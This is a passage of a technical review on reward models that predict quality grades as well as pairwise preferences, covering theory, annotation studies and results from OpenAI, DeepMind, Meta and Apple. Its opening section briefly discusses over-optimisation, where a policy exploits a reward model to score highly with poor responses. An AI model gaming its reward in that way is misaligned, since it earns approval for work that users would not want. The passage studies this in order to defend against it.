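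Zhang and colleagues assume that grades and preferences are positively correlated, and argue from this that the information gain is strictly positive. But the relevant term is squared, so a grade that reliably goes with worse responses would add just as much information. To help accuracy, a grade needs to be related to preference, but the relationship can run in either direction.

### A floor under the grades

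The assumption of positive correlation matters more in another theorem from the same paper, which concerns over-optimisation. It states that, for every response,

average predicted grade ≥ c × reward − ε,

where c and ε are constants that depend on the data and the embedding. If c is positive, a policy can't earn a very high reward with a response whose predicted grades are all terrible. Only the total correlation across the qualities has to be positive, so one quality, such as verbosity, may go against preference if the others make up for it.

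The proof splits the grade heads' average weights into a part parallel to the preference head's weights and a remainder. The parallel part gives c × reward, and ε bounds how much the remainder could subtract. Zhang and colleagues never estimate ε, but their formula for it divides by the square root of the smallest variance of the embedding differences in any direction. They also say that the embedding has more dimensions than the data's intrinsic rank, which suggests that the differences hardly vary in some directions. In that case ε could be larger than the entire grading scale, and the floor would exclude nothing.

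Even a useful floor doesn't determine how responses rank. With c = 0.5 and ε = 1, rewards of 3 and 1 guarantee average grades of at least 0.5 and −0.5. On a scale from 0 to 4, the response with the higher reward could still have an average grade of 1 and the other 3. Also, the floor applies to the predicted grades, which may be wrong for the unusual responses that a policy finds when it exploits a reward model.

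The proof doesn't establish that joint training creates the link, either. It takes the embedding as given and derives the best linear heads for it, so the same algebra would apply to heads fitted separately on a frozen network. Zhang and colleagues argue that c falls to zero without a trained grade head because C_M is then zero. But they define C_M as the average product of embeddings and grades in the data, which doesn't depend on whether a head is trained. The proof also replaces the Bradley–Terry loss with a squared loss, and the two don't generally have the same best direction. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why joint training would make a policy harder to fool, though it may well do so.

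### Offsets that belong to the prompt

An offset shared by all responses to a prompt cancels out when those responses are compared, but it can bias a model trained on their grades. Suppose an easy prompt has three short responses and one long one, and annotators grade all four 5. A hard prompt has one short response and three long ones, all graded 3. Length doesn't affect the grade within either prompt. Yet the short responses average 4.5 and the long ones 3.5, so a model that predicts grades from length alone will predict a grade one point higher for short responses. Adding more prompts of the same two kinds won't correct this error. A model trained on differences between responses to the same prompt will correctly give length no weight.

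*Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem for numerical rewards. It assumes that the true reward is f(x, a) + b(x), where f depends on the prompt x and the response a, and the offset b depends only on the prompt. Pointwise regression fits each reward directly. Difference regression fits the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so b(x) cancels.

Their first results concern a model chosen from a finite list of candidate functions. Leaving out constants and a factor for the length of the list, the bounds on the squared error in predicting differences between responses are

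pointwise: 2ε + (F² + F·R)/N_x + σ²/N

differences: F²/N_x + (σ² + F·R)/N.

Here N_x is the number of prompts, N the total number of responses, σ² the label noise, F the largest value any candidate function takes, and R the largest reward. The term ε is now the squared error of the best candidate on the list, including any error that comes only from the offset. It doesn't shrink with more data, and the bound for difference regression doesn't contain it. That bound also divides F·R by N instead of N_x, which halves the term when there are two responses per prompt. These are upper bounds, so a smaller bound for one method doesn't prove that it always does better. But Lee and colleagues also construct a case in which pointwise regression keeps making poor choices while difference regression almost always finds the best response.

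For linear models, neither method is always more accurate. Difference regression removes the bias from offsets, but it can learn only from properties that vary between responses to the same prompt. If nearly all responses to a prompt share the property that matters, most differences contain only noise. Pointwise regression can still learn about the property by comparing rewards across prompts, provided the offsets don't bias its estimate.

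Lee and colleagues show both effects in a toy problem with 200 prompts and eight responses each. The reward depends on a property with two possible values, and which value is better depends on the prompt. They varied how often the rarer value appeared and how large the offsets were relative to the rest of the reward. Regret is the reward lost by not choosing the best response, and the table gives the regret of pointwise regression minus that of difference regression. A negative number means pointwise regression did better.

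| Share of responses with the rarer value | No offset | Offset 0.25 | Offset 0.5 | Offset 1 | Offset 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.8390 | −0.8330 | −0.8154 | −0.7472 | −0.5686 |
| 2% | −0.0040 | +0.0014 | +0.0188 | +0.0813 | +0.2485 |
| 20% | −0.0002 | +0.0019 | +0.0090 | +0.0340 | +0.1250 |
| 50% | −0.0001 | +0.0000 | +0.0002 | +0.0012 | +0.0045 |

Without offsets, pointwise regression is better, but its advantage is small except when the rarer value never appears. When the rarer value appears in 2% of responses, even a small offset makes pointwise regression worse, although the result at 0.25 is barely distinguishable from zero.

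They also ran a test on language-model responses. For each of 1,000 prompts, they generated 1,000 responses with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and scored them with three existing reward models. They then trained linear scorers on the frozen embeddings, using 800 prompts and between 2 and 512 scored responses per prompt. The scorers picked the best response to each of the other 200 prompts. With 64 or more responses per prompt, difference regression had clearly lower regret for all three reward models. With 512, it reduced regret by 9.7% and 13.0% for two Skywork models and by 24.0% for ArmoRM.

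Annotators usually see only two or a few responses per prompt, so the advantage at 64 or more responses may not carry over to human grades. The scores came from reward models instead of people, and the experiment doesn't show whether offsets caused the difference. In a further test on 100 competition mathematics problems, a scorer trained on preferences derived from numerical values guided a search to 16 correct answers against 15 with one kind of head, and 13 against 10 with another. These differences could easily be due to chance.

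### What offsets mean for grade heads

Lee and colleagues compare the two losses as alternatives in their theorems and language-model tests. They also minimise a weighted sum of the losses, but only in the toy problem, choosing the weight by how well the result predicts differences on held-out prompts. The weighted sum's regret was close to that of the better method wherever the rarer value appeared at all. But it trains one predictor on one set of labels, whereas joint training combines comparisons with separate grades and gives each its own head.

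In Apple's loss, the preference head learns from differences, so offsets in the grades don't enter its loss. The grade heads learn pointwise and have to fit the offsets. If they fit them using features of the prompt, which are the same for both responses, those features cancel in the reward gap and do no direct damage, though they use some of the network's capacity. If they fit them using features of the response, such as brevity in the example, the embedding will represent brevity more strongly than preferences warrant. The preference head can learn to give brevity little weight, but only with enough comparisons.

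A developer who predicts grades as numbers can remove the offsets by subtracting each prompt's average from both the grades and the predictions. As with grade heads trained on comparisons, this makes two harmless responses indistinguishable from two equally harmful ones, so it loses the most information about qualities that rarely differ within a prompt. Training on differences for truthfulness and on the original grades for harmlessness may therefore work best, although none of these experiments tests that combination.

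### When a second task helps or harms

Researchers study shared embeddings directly in work on multi-task learning, in which one network learns several tasks at once. They call it negative transfer when adding a task makes the network worse at the one they care about. *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning* (Wu, Zhang and Ré, 2020) studies networks with a shared module and one output head per task, the same arrangement as a reward model with grade heads.

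They show that in a linear model, if the shared module has at least as many output dimensions as there are tasks, the best fit can give each task the solution it would have reached if trained alone, so nothing transfers between tasks. A smaller module forces the tasks to share dimensions, which can help or harm them. A reward model with one preference head and four grade heads has five tasks, and the Llama embeddings in Lee and colleagues' test have 3,072 dimensions, so on this theory the grades might not affect the preference head at all.

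Large networks don't follow the linear theory closely, because training stops long before every task has reached its best fit, and the path of training depends on all the losses. Results on real tasks are mixed. Wu and colleagues trained an LSTM, an older type of language network, on six text-classification tasks. The best shared module had 100 dimensions, compared with 1,205 for the six separate models combined, and average accuracy rose from 82.6% to 85.1%. But accuracy on classifying questions fell from 85.7% to 78.7%, so a developer who uses only one head can lose accuracy even when the average improves.

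A large network may not prevent harm either. On graph data, *Boosting Multitask Learning on Graphs through Higher-Order Task Affinities* (2023) reports that negative transfer persisted in wider networks. It also reports that tasks which each helped on their own could reduce accuracy when added together. If the same is true of grades, testing truthfulness and verbosity separately won't show whether to use both.

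The similarity of the tasks also matters. In a linear model, each task has a vector of ideal weights, and the angle between two vectors measures how much the tasks have in common. *Transfer Learning for Benign Overfitting in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2025) finds that, for inputs that vary equally in all directions, transfer always adds some variance, so it helps only if it removes more bias than that. Transfer is harmful whenever the difference between the two vectors is at least as long as the target vector. For vectors of equal length, this happens at angles of 60 degrees or more (a cosine of at most 0.5), while at smaller angles transfer may or may not help.

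Similar tasks can still interfere if their data differ. Wu and colleagues simulated two tasks whose weight vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.96. The added task helped when the inputs of both tasks varied in the same directions, but when they varied in different directions it did harm until it had many more examples. *Precise High-Dimensional Asymptotics for Quantifying Heterogeneous Transfers* (2020) also derives how differences in the tasks' inputs and weights can make transfer helpful or harmful. These results are another reason to rate the same responses that annotators compare, as Apple does.

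Wu and colleagues also prove how much data the added task needs, but the guarantee is weak because its bound on the relative error includes a term that no amount of data removes. This term is at least six times the sine of the angle between the tasks, so even at a cosine of 0.96 it is at least 168%. The bound is informative only when the tasks are almost identical, and grades and preferences differ too much for that.

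Theory can't predict the effect for a particular dataset, so a developer may want to watch for conflict during training by measuring the cosine between the gradients of the comparison loss and the grade loss with respect to the shared parameters. If the cosine is negative, a step that improves the grade predictions makes the comparison loss worse. *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity* (2018) reports mostly negative cosines for distantly related tasks and higher cosines for closely related ones. When the auxiliary loss was switched off whenever the cosine was negative, the network eventually did as well as one trained on the main task alone. However, the measurements were noisy, and the method removes harmful updates without finding the most helpful ones.

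The combined step can still reduce the comparison loss when the cosine is negative. A small step increases that loss only if λ(g·a) is below −|g|². If the grade gradient is three times as long as the comparison gradient and their cosine is −0.2, the comparison loss still falls as long as λ is less than 1.67. Conflict also doesn't always reduce accuracy on new comparisons. Label smoothing, for example, limits overfitting by opposing the comparison loss on every pair. Switching off the grade loss whenever the gradients conflict could therefore remove the regularisation the developer added it for.

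## What annotation studies show about grades

Several research teams have collected both grades and comparisons for the same responses. Their data show how noisy grades are and how closely they follow annotators' preferences. Grades and comparisons often disagree, mostly on close pairs and pairs with tied grades.

### The same responses, graded and compared

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) reports the most direct test, on 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model. Thirteen workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk graded the overall quality of single responses from 1 to 7. Another thirteen compared the pairs and could answer "equal". GPT-3.5 did both tasks on 42,000 pairs. The researchers then converted the grades to comparisons, counting the response with the higher grade as the winner and equal grades as a tie.

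The converted grades disagreed with the direct comparisons on 59.4% of pairs for people and 58% for GPT-3.5. In most of these cases, one method gave a tie and the other gave a winner.

| Result of the two methods | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| Both tied | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| One tie, one winner | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

When both methods gave a winner, they picked different responses 34% of the time for people and 38% for GPT-3.5. Overall agreement was only slightly better than chance. For people, the two methods agreed on 40.6% of pairs, while unrelated labels with the same shares of ties and winners would agree on 33%.

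Annotators also disagree when they do the same task, so these figures don't prove that people judge differently when they grade. Bansal and colleagues checked one worker's comparisons against the majority of three others, giving half credit when only one side said "equal", and found 62.7% agreement. By the same rule, agreement between the workers' grades and their comparisons was 63.1%. This second figure combines several workers' labels on each side, so it should be higher if both tasks measure the same thing, but the gap between grading and comparing is clearly much smaller than the 59.4% disagreement suggests. The researchers also collected grades for both responses side by side. These disagreed with the original grades on 58% of pairs, about as often as grades disagreed with comparisons.

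Training on many labels averages out random errors, so it gives a better test of whether grades and comparisons differ systematically. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's comparisons and another on its grades, converted to comparisons so that both models used the same loss. Each model picked the best of 64 responses to 553 prompts, and GPT-3.5 judged the picks against those of a reference model. When it judged by comparing, the model trained on comparisons won 47.3% of the time and the model trained on grades 45%. When it judged by grading, the figures were 42% and 46%. Each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, but the same pattern appeared with other reward models. Grades therefore seem somewhat biased relative to comparisons, as well as noisy.

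The workers' explanations suggest where the bias comes from. One prompt required a question containing a blank, and neither response included one. The workers who graded the responses took off points for ignoring the instructions. Those who compared them mostly chose the livelier response, and one worker called the other response "kind of boring". Seeing two responses together draws attention to their differences, even if both have the same serious fault.

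Grades and comparisons conflicted more often on close pairs. Among pairs that people graded unequally, the average gap was 1.58 points when the comparison favoured the higher-graded response and 1.28 when it favoured the lower-graded one. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the pairs responsible for most inconsistency in model judges often matter least for recovering a ranking. Those pairs still count fully towards preference accuracy.

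### Closer agreement in later studies

Later studies report fewer conflicts, but their data differ. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) used the same definition of conflict on 10,800 pairs of responses from a range of models and found that grades and comparisons by Llama-3.1-70B conflicted on 23.3% of pairs. The researchers balanced the data so that every score was equally common, which probably made ties and close pairs rarer than in ordinary annotation. The lower rate is therefore weak evidence that newer models are more consistent.

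*Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a paper on training agents for caregiving, derived preferences from the difference between a model's average grades for two responses. These preferences matched the majority of three human votes on 81.3% of 400 pairs. Combining many labels for each text also brings direct scores and comparisons into closer agreement. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025), experts' direct scores for one set of texts correlated at 0.85 with scores fitted to people's comparisons.

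NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset is more relevant to Apple's method, because the same annotators graded the responses and then compared them. At least three annotators graded each of 21,362 responses, two per prompt, from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024, *HelpSteer2*). Annotators then had to choose the better response and mark it as slightly better, better or much better, unless both were too bad to compare (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024, *HelpSteer2-Preference*).

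Preference strength had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference between the two responses' helpfulness grades, so that difference accounts for 81% of the variation in strength. A developer who already records preference strength, as Apple does, would learn little more from an overall helpfulness grade about the gap between two responses.

Agreement may have been so much closer here than on Mechanical Turk because the annotators saw both responses, the responses came from two different sources, and NVIDIA filtered out inconsistent labels. An annotator who has just graded one response 4 and the other 2 is also likely to choose the first for consistency, so some of the agreement may reflect errors shared by the grades and the choices.

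### How reliable the labels are

NVIDIA measured agreement with a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.465 for helpfulness grades in the initial collection and 0.489 for unfiltered preferences, so the two tasks were about equally reliable.

Clearer guidelines, quality checks and filtering raised kappa for helpfulness to 0.791. NVIDIA used up to five annotators per response, kept the three who agreed most, and dropped samples on which even those three were far apart. It discarded about half of the annotations. Similar filtering raised kappa for preferences to 0.843, and dropping pairs without a clear winner raised it to 0.878. NVIDIA's later dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), reaches 0.890 on 40,476 comparisons.

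Keeping only labels that agree raises kappa even if those labels are no more accurate, so the unfiltered figures are a better guide to what a developer can expect from one annotator per response.

Annotators can also agree on which responses are better but use the scale differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of image aesthetics, annotators' average grades ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale. One annotator gave a 1 or a 5 in 10% of cases and another in 81%. Each annotator's ranking correlated with the group's at 0.78 to 0.92 when they compared images and at 0.71 to 0.87 when they graded them. These differences in scale use are noise for a grade head unless the developer adjusts for them.

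### Qualities that overlap

HelpSteer2 also shows how much each quality adds to an overall judgement of helpfulness.

| Quality | Average grade (0–4) | Initial kappa | Final kappa | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 2.87 | 0.465 | 0.791 | 1 |
| Correctness | 2.96 | 0.472 | 0.793 | 0.943 |
| Coherence | 3.64 | 0.169 | 0.428 | 0.498 |
| Complexity | 1.70 | 0.293 | 0.427 | 0.181 |
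| Verbosity | 2.00 | 0.342 | 0.548 | 0.060 |

Helpfulness grades explain 89% of the variance in correctness grades, so the two are almost duplicates. Adding a correctness head to a model that already has a helpfulness head would mostly push the shared embedding in the same direction, much like increasing λ for the helpfulness grades.

Annotators who overrate a response's correctness probably tend to overrate its helpfulness too, so grading both of these near-duplicate qualities may do little to reduce noise. If kappa is read as the share of variance in one annotator's grades that isn't noise, the average of three annotators' grades is about 92% signal. If annotators' errors on the two qualities were independent, the correlation between two such averages could be at most about 0.92, but the measured correlation is 0.943.

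The other three qualities overlap less with helpfulness, but annotators agree on them less, and they predict less reliably which response is better. Another problem with coherence is that most responses score near the top of the scale.

A quality that barely correlates with helpfulness can still be useful. *HelpSteer2* argues that predicting verbosity helps a model separate length from quality, so it is less likely to reward responses merely for being long. Verbosity's correlation with helpfulness could also be close to zero because medium-length responses are best, in which case length would still matter.

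These correlations change with the models that write the responses. In the original HelpSteer dataset, whose responses came from a weaker model, helpfulness had a correlation of 0.853 with correctness, 0.635 with coherence and 0.256 with verbosity. As responses improve, a head that predicts a quality nearly all of them have becomes less useful. The published correlations are also calculated across all prompts, so they may not hold among responses to the same prompt.

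### Ties on coarse scales

Apple's three-level scale makes ties likely. Suppose 80% of responses have no truthfulness issue, 15% have a minor one and 5% have a major one. Two responses drawn independently would get the same grade 66.5% of the time, nearly always "no issue". Ties would probably be more common in real pairs, since an easy prompt tends to produce two truthful answers. The truthfulness grades would then rank one response above the other in fewer than a third of pairs.

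Longer scales produce many ties too. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) measured how often models' grades match GPT-4's preferences, first counting ties as wrong and then as right. The difference between the two results is the share of ties.

| Grader | Scale | Pairs with tied grades |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators, HelpSteer2 helpfulness | 5 points | 26.8% |
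| Mechanical Turk workers, Bansal and colleagues | 7 points | 40.8% |
| GPT-3.5, Bansal and colleagues | 7 points | 57.4% |
| Llama 70B, *Reference-Free Rating* | 5 points | 42.5% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, *Reference-Free Rating* | 5 points | 69.0% |

Annotators often prefer one of two responses that received the same grade. In HelpSteer2, annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness grades. On Mechanical Turk, comparisons produced a winner for 67% of tied pairs. In these cases, the comparison provides ranking information that the overall grade does not.

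Excluding ties, Llama 70B's grades matched GPT-4's preference on 87% of pairs, but InternLM's matched on only 55%, little better than guessing. A developer therefore needs to know both how often grades tie and how accurate they are when they don't.

A finer scale can break ties. *TrustJudge* has the judge grade on a scale of up to 100 points, then averages the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. Together with changes to how the judge compares responses, this reduced conflicts from 23.3% to 14.9%. But a finer scale isn't always better. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), twelve graduate students and several models graded the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, and the students and models agreed with each other most on the 0–5 scale.

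A trained grade head outputs probabilities, so it can give two responses different expected grades even if their labels tie. It might assign a 95% chance of "no issue" to one and 70% to the other, because the second resembles responses with known errors. The head has to learn this distinction from other responses whose grades differ, because these two have the same label.

### Grades written by models

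A language model can grade far more responses than a team of annotators can. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 grade 255,864 responses from 17 models on a scale of 1 to 5 for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. To make the grades more consistent, they gave GPT-4 written criteria for each score, showed it four responses to the same prompt together and asked it to explain its grades.

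A reward model trained only on the averages of these grades predicted human preferences with 66.8% accuracy across four datasets. Adding public preference data raised its accuracy to 71.0%. The grades contain information about what people prefer, though the experiment doesn't show how they compare with the same number of human grades.

A small average error can make a model's grades seem closer to people's than they are. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, GPT-3.5's grades differed from the mean of three people's grades by 0.9 points on average, while a fourth person's differed by 1.08. But GPT-3.5 mostly gave 5s and 6s and rarely gave a 7, though people often did. A grader that stays near the middle of the usual range will have a small average error even if it doesn't distinguish good responses from better ones.

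*Reference-Free Rating* reports similar problems across 12 model judges. On a ten-point scale, preferred responses nearly always scored high, often above 8, but rejected responses scored only slightly lower. When the judges graded the same responses repeatedly, at least one grade in five differed from the judge's most common grade for that response.

There is also evidence that UltraFeedback is noisy. *HelpSteer2-Preference* cites a 2024 study by Shen and colleagues in which a Llama 2 model trained on UltraFeedback scored below 55% on RewardBench's Chat Hard category, little better than guessing. They attributed this to noisy labels, but found the same problem with HH-RLHF, a dataset of human comparisons. Human grades can be just as poor. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored 59.7% on Chat Hard when NVIDIA trained it on the original HelpSteer, which had one annotator per response, and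 80.3% when trained on HelpSteer2. The two datasets also differ in their prompts and responses, so annotation quality may not explain the whole difference.

Superficial features sway model-written grades less often than model-written comparisons. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) tested whether such features, when a model judge is biased towards them, could change its verdict on a worse response. These features reversed about 35% of comparisons but changed only 9% of absolute scores. Part of the scores' stability may come from coarse scales, on which a small change in the judge's assessment often leaves the score the same. But the result suggests that grades could help correct comparisons that these features have skewed.

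### Grading as a guide to comparing

Grading could also improve a reward model even if the grades are not in its loss. An annotator who has to check a response for false claims before choosing a winner may notice an error they would miss in a quick comparison. If Apple's grading questions help its annotators in this way, even a plain Bradley–Terry model trained on their comparisons would benefit.

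The evidence for this is indirect. NVIDIA's initial analysis suggested that annotators who graded two responses in sequence gave better-calibrated grades and were less likely to work carelessly, but this finding is about grades, not comparisons. When Cui and colleagues replaced their four separate grades with a single overall score, which GPT-4 gave after seeing each response alone, accuracy fell from 65.2% to 62.0% on one human-preference dataset and changed by at most a point on the other three. Splitting the judgement into four qualities may have helped, but so may showing GPT-4 all four responses together.

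HelpSteer2's annotators also explained their preferences in writing. According to a language model that classified the explanations, 77.5% discussed helpfulness, 61.4% correctness, 30.3% coherence, 23.6% verbosity and 8.0% complexity. Only 5.9% mentioned stylistic traits such as friendliness or humour. The annotators had just graded responses on those five qualities, which may have focused their attention on them. But the guidelines also told them to prioritise instruction following, then correctness, formatting and clarity, which could have had the same effect without any grading.

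Such guidance also has a drawback if the developer wants to predict ordinary users' preferences. Someone who has just checked a response for truthfulness and harmlessness may give those qualities more weight than a user would, and give less weight to qualities that aren't on the form, such as humour. The comparisons could become more consistent but represent users less well.

A developer could measure how grading affects comparisons by randomly assigning annotators to compare responses with or without grading them first, then checking both sets of comparisons against careful expert judgements. Setting λ to zero removes the grade loss but doesn't measure this effect, because the model still trains on comparisons that the grading questions influenced. If a developer found that the grade loss made no difference and removed the questions to save time, the comparisons could get worse.

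## What developers reported from their own models

OpenAI, DeepMind, Meta and Apple have trained reward models to predict extra labels as well as comparisons. OpenAI found no significant gain in accuracy. DeepMind and Apple reported improvements but gave no figures, and Meta measured a gain of 0.8 points. The extra labels differed between the companies, and some were not quality ratings.

### OpenAI's null result

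*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web and quoting pages as references. Nearly all the questions came from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. OpenAI collected about 21,500 comparisons, trained its final reward models on about 16,000 of them and kept the other 5,500 for evaluation.

Each comparison took about ten minutes, because the full procedure asked annotators for much more than a winner.

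| Label | What the annotator judged | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | The references one answer relied on | Grade |
| Support and relevance | Each claim in one answer | Grade of part of a response |
| Unsupported information, irrelevant information, usefulness of the information, coherence | Both answers together | Comparison on one quality |
| Overall usefulness | Both answers together | The comparison used for training |

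OpenAI trained its reward model on only the overall rating, and merged "much better" with "better". Nakano and colleagues tried predicting "some of the other information" as an auxiliary loss, but this did not significantly improve validation accuracy. They don't say which labels they chose, how heavily they weighted the loss or how much the accuracy changed. If they chose the ratings of unsupported information or coherence, they were adding more comparisons between answers, so the result doesn't clearly show whether grading each response separately helps.

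The extra labels were relevant to the preferences. OpenAI told annotators to give most weight to whether an answer contained unsupported information, and annotators had often marked every claim for support shortly before choosing. But many of these labels were probably missing. For most of the project, annotators had to complete the full procedure only 10% of the time and could otherwise skip everything except the overall rating. If they always skipped what they could, only about 1,600 of the 16,000 training comparisons had the extra labels. Towards the end, OpenAI made the comparative ratings of unsupported information and coherence compulsory, so those were probably more complete than the grades.

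The test could also have missed a small gain. If the models with and without the auxiliary loss differed in correctness on 10% of the 5,500 evaluation pairs, the difference in accuracy would have a standard error of about 0.4 points. A true gain of half a point would then usually look like chance, but a gain of 2 points would not. As with Apple's grading questions, the careful procedure may have improved the comparisons used to train both models. Nakano and colleagues still called the idea a promising direction for research.

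### DeepMind's labels for evidence

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used labels closer to Apple's grades. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) presents GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter model that backs each answer with a word-for-word quote from a web page. Raters saw two answers to a question and marked whether each was plausible, meaning a reasonable, on-topic reply, and whether its quote was enough to show that the whole answer was true. They then chose the answer they preferred or declared a tie. The reward model learned to predict the preferences and the two yes-or-no labels.

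Raters judged GopherCite's answers both plausible and supported on 80% of questions from one dataset and 67% from ELI5. These results don't show how much the auxiliary loss contributed, since the system also depended on web search, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. DeepMind had also used the same labels to select answers for fine-tuning, so their effect wasn't limited to the auxiliary loss.

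GopherCite also used its reward model to choose which questions to decline. When it declined about a third of them, the share of good answers among the rest rose from 80% to 90% on the first dataset and from 67% to 80% on ELI5. This requires comparing rewards across questions, and training on comparisons alone doesn't put those rewards on a common scale. "Plausible" and "supported" each mean the same thing for every question, so predicting them could make rewards more comparable across questions. Preference accuracy would not measure this benefit, because it depends only on which of two answers to the same question scores higher.

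DeepMind did report a benefit for preference modelling in its next system, Sparrow, a dialogue agent built on the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. According to *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), raters chose the best of four responses, two of which came with quotes from a web search. Before choosing, they judged whether each response was plausible and whether its quotes supported it or, if it had no quotes, whether facts from the web could support it. The preference model scored each response, and a softmax turned the scores into the probability that a rater would choose each one, which extends the Bradley–Terry model from two responses to several.

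DeepMind added two auxiliary losses and found that they "improved preference modelling", but it gives no figure for the improvement. One loss trained the model to predict whether the responses with quotes were plausible and supported. The other pushed the scores of all the responses in a comparison below zero when raters said that they were all poor.

Pushing all the scores down by the same amount doesn't directly help the model choose between responses, because the differences between scores stay the same. This loss could improve the ranking only by changing the network's parameters, for instance by helping it recognise poor responses in general. DeepMind reports only the combined effect of the two losses, so the grades for plausibility and support may account for all, some or none of the improvement.

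DeepMind also trained Sparrow's reward model to penalise off-topic responses by adding a random response from elsewhere in the data to each comparison, as an option that should lose. This teaches the model part of what the plausibility grade measures and needs no extra annotation. DeepMind also froze the first 64 of Chinchilla's 80 layers and trained only the last 16, which limited how far any auxiliary loss could change the shared embedding.

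A fixed zero point was also useful in Sparrow because DeepMind picked responses by multiplying a preference term by a rule score. The preference term was σ(R − R_average), where R is the response's preference score and R_average is the average score on a validation set. The rule score came from a separate model that estimated whether the response followed DeepMind's rules. Suppose two responses score 1 and 0 relative to the average. Their preference terms are 0.73 and 0.50, so the lower-scoring response needs a rule score about 46% higher to win. If both scores are 3 points too high, the terms become 0.98 and 0.95, and a rule score 4% higher is enough. An offset that doesn't affect preference accuracy can therefore change which response the user sees.

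### Meta's safety term

*LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) provides the only before-and-after figures from these companies. Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, and used an auxiliary loss to teach the safety model to tell safe responses from unsafe ones. The annotators who compared the responses for safety also supplied the safety labels. In 18% of the safety data, the chosen response was safe and the rejected one unsafe. Both were safe in 47% and both unsafe in 35%. Meta left out pairs in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, so the safety labels never contradicted the comparisons.

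| | Share of safety data | Without the term | With the term | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, safe response chosen over unsafe | 18% | 93.0% | 94.3% | +1.3 |
| Accuracy, both responses safe | 47% | 56.0% | 56.9% | +0.9 |
| Accuracy, both responses unsafe | 35% | 59.5% | 59.9% | +0.4 |
| Average accuracy | | 63.7% | 64.5% | +0.8 |
| Recall of unsafe responses | | 73.0% | 90.4% | +17.4 |

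Touvron and colleagues don't state the size of the safety test set, so readers can't tell whether the 0.8-point gain in accuracy is larger than sampling error. Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch of annotation, and its 14 batches covered both safety and helpfulness, so the safety test set could contain between about 1,000 and 14,000 pairs. If only one of the two models was right on 10% of pairs, the standard error of the gain would be 1.0 point with 1,000 pairs and 0.27 points with 14,000. The gain would be well within chance in the smaller set and three standard errors above zero in the larger one, reaching two standard errors at about 6,250 pairs.

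Accuracy rose in all three groups, which is mildly encouraging, but some of these differences could come from very few pairs. In a test set of 1,000 pairs, the 1.3-point gain on pairs with one safe and one unsafe response would come from about two pairs. Touvron and colleagues also report only one figure for each version of the model, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

Weighting the accuracies in the table by each pair type's share of the safety data gives averages of 63.9% and 64.7%, close to the published ones, so the test set probably has a similar mix of pairs. On that assumption, pairs with two safe responses contribute 0.42 points of the gain, pairs with one of each 0.23, and pairs with two unsafe responses 0.14. More than two-thirds of the gain therefore comes from pairs whose responses share a safety label, where the label can't show which response is better.

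If those gains are real, training on the safety labels must have changed the network in a way that also helps it judge other differences between responses. Apple hopes its grades will have the same effect. But Meta's test has no control, such as training on shuffled labels, to check whether the content of the labels mattered.

*LLAMA 2* also tests a different change to the loss, a margin based on preference strength, which needs no safety labels or other grades. On the helpfulness test set, the margin raised average accuracy from 62.5% to 63.0%, or to 62.9% with larger margins. This gain is similar in size to the safety term's, but the test sets differ and neither gain is clearly larger. Accuracy was still rising as Meta collected more comparisons, so more comparisons might also have helped, but Touvron and colleagues don't compare their benefit with that of safety labels at equal cost.

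Meta seems to have kept the safety term. Average accuracy with the term was 64.5%, the same as for its final safety reward model.

### Why recall rose more than accuracy

The rise in recall from 73.0% to 90.4% is far too large for sampling error to explain, because 1,000 test pairs would contain about 880 unsafe responses at the proportions Meta reported.

Recall here is the share of unsafe responses that receive a negative reward, which is equivalent to a score below 0.5 after applying the sigmoid. It depends on where the rewards lie relative to zero, which the comparison loss does not constrain, whereas accuracy depends only on which of two rewards is higher. Accuracy also had little to gain from better separation of safe and unsafe responses, because only 18% of pairs contained one of each and the model already ranked 93% of those correctly. Ranking all of them correctly would have raised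 the average by only about 1.3 points.

Touvron and colleagues describe the safety term in words and give no formula with the results. A similar loss appears in *Safe RLHF* (2023), which trains a reward model for helpfulness and a separate "cost model", whose output should be higher for more harmful responses. If c_more is the cost of the more harmful response in a pair and c_less the cost of the other, the loss, as written out in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), is

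−log σ(c_more − c_less) − log σ(s_more · c_more) − log σ(s_less · c_less).

Each s is +1 if annotators labelled that response unsafe and −1 if they labelled it safe. The first term is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. The other two terms push the costs of unsafe responses above zero and the costs of safe responses below zero.

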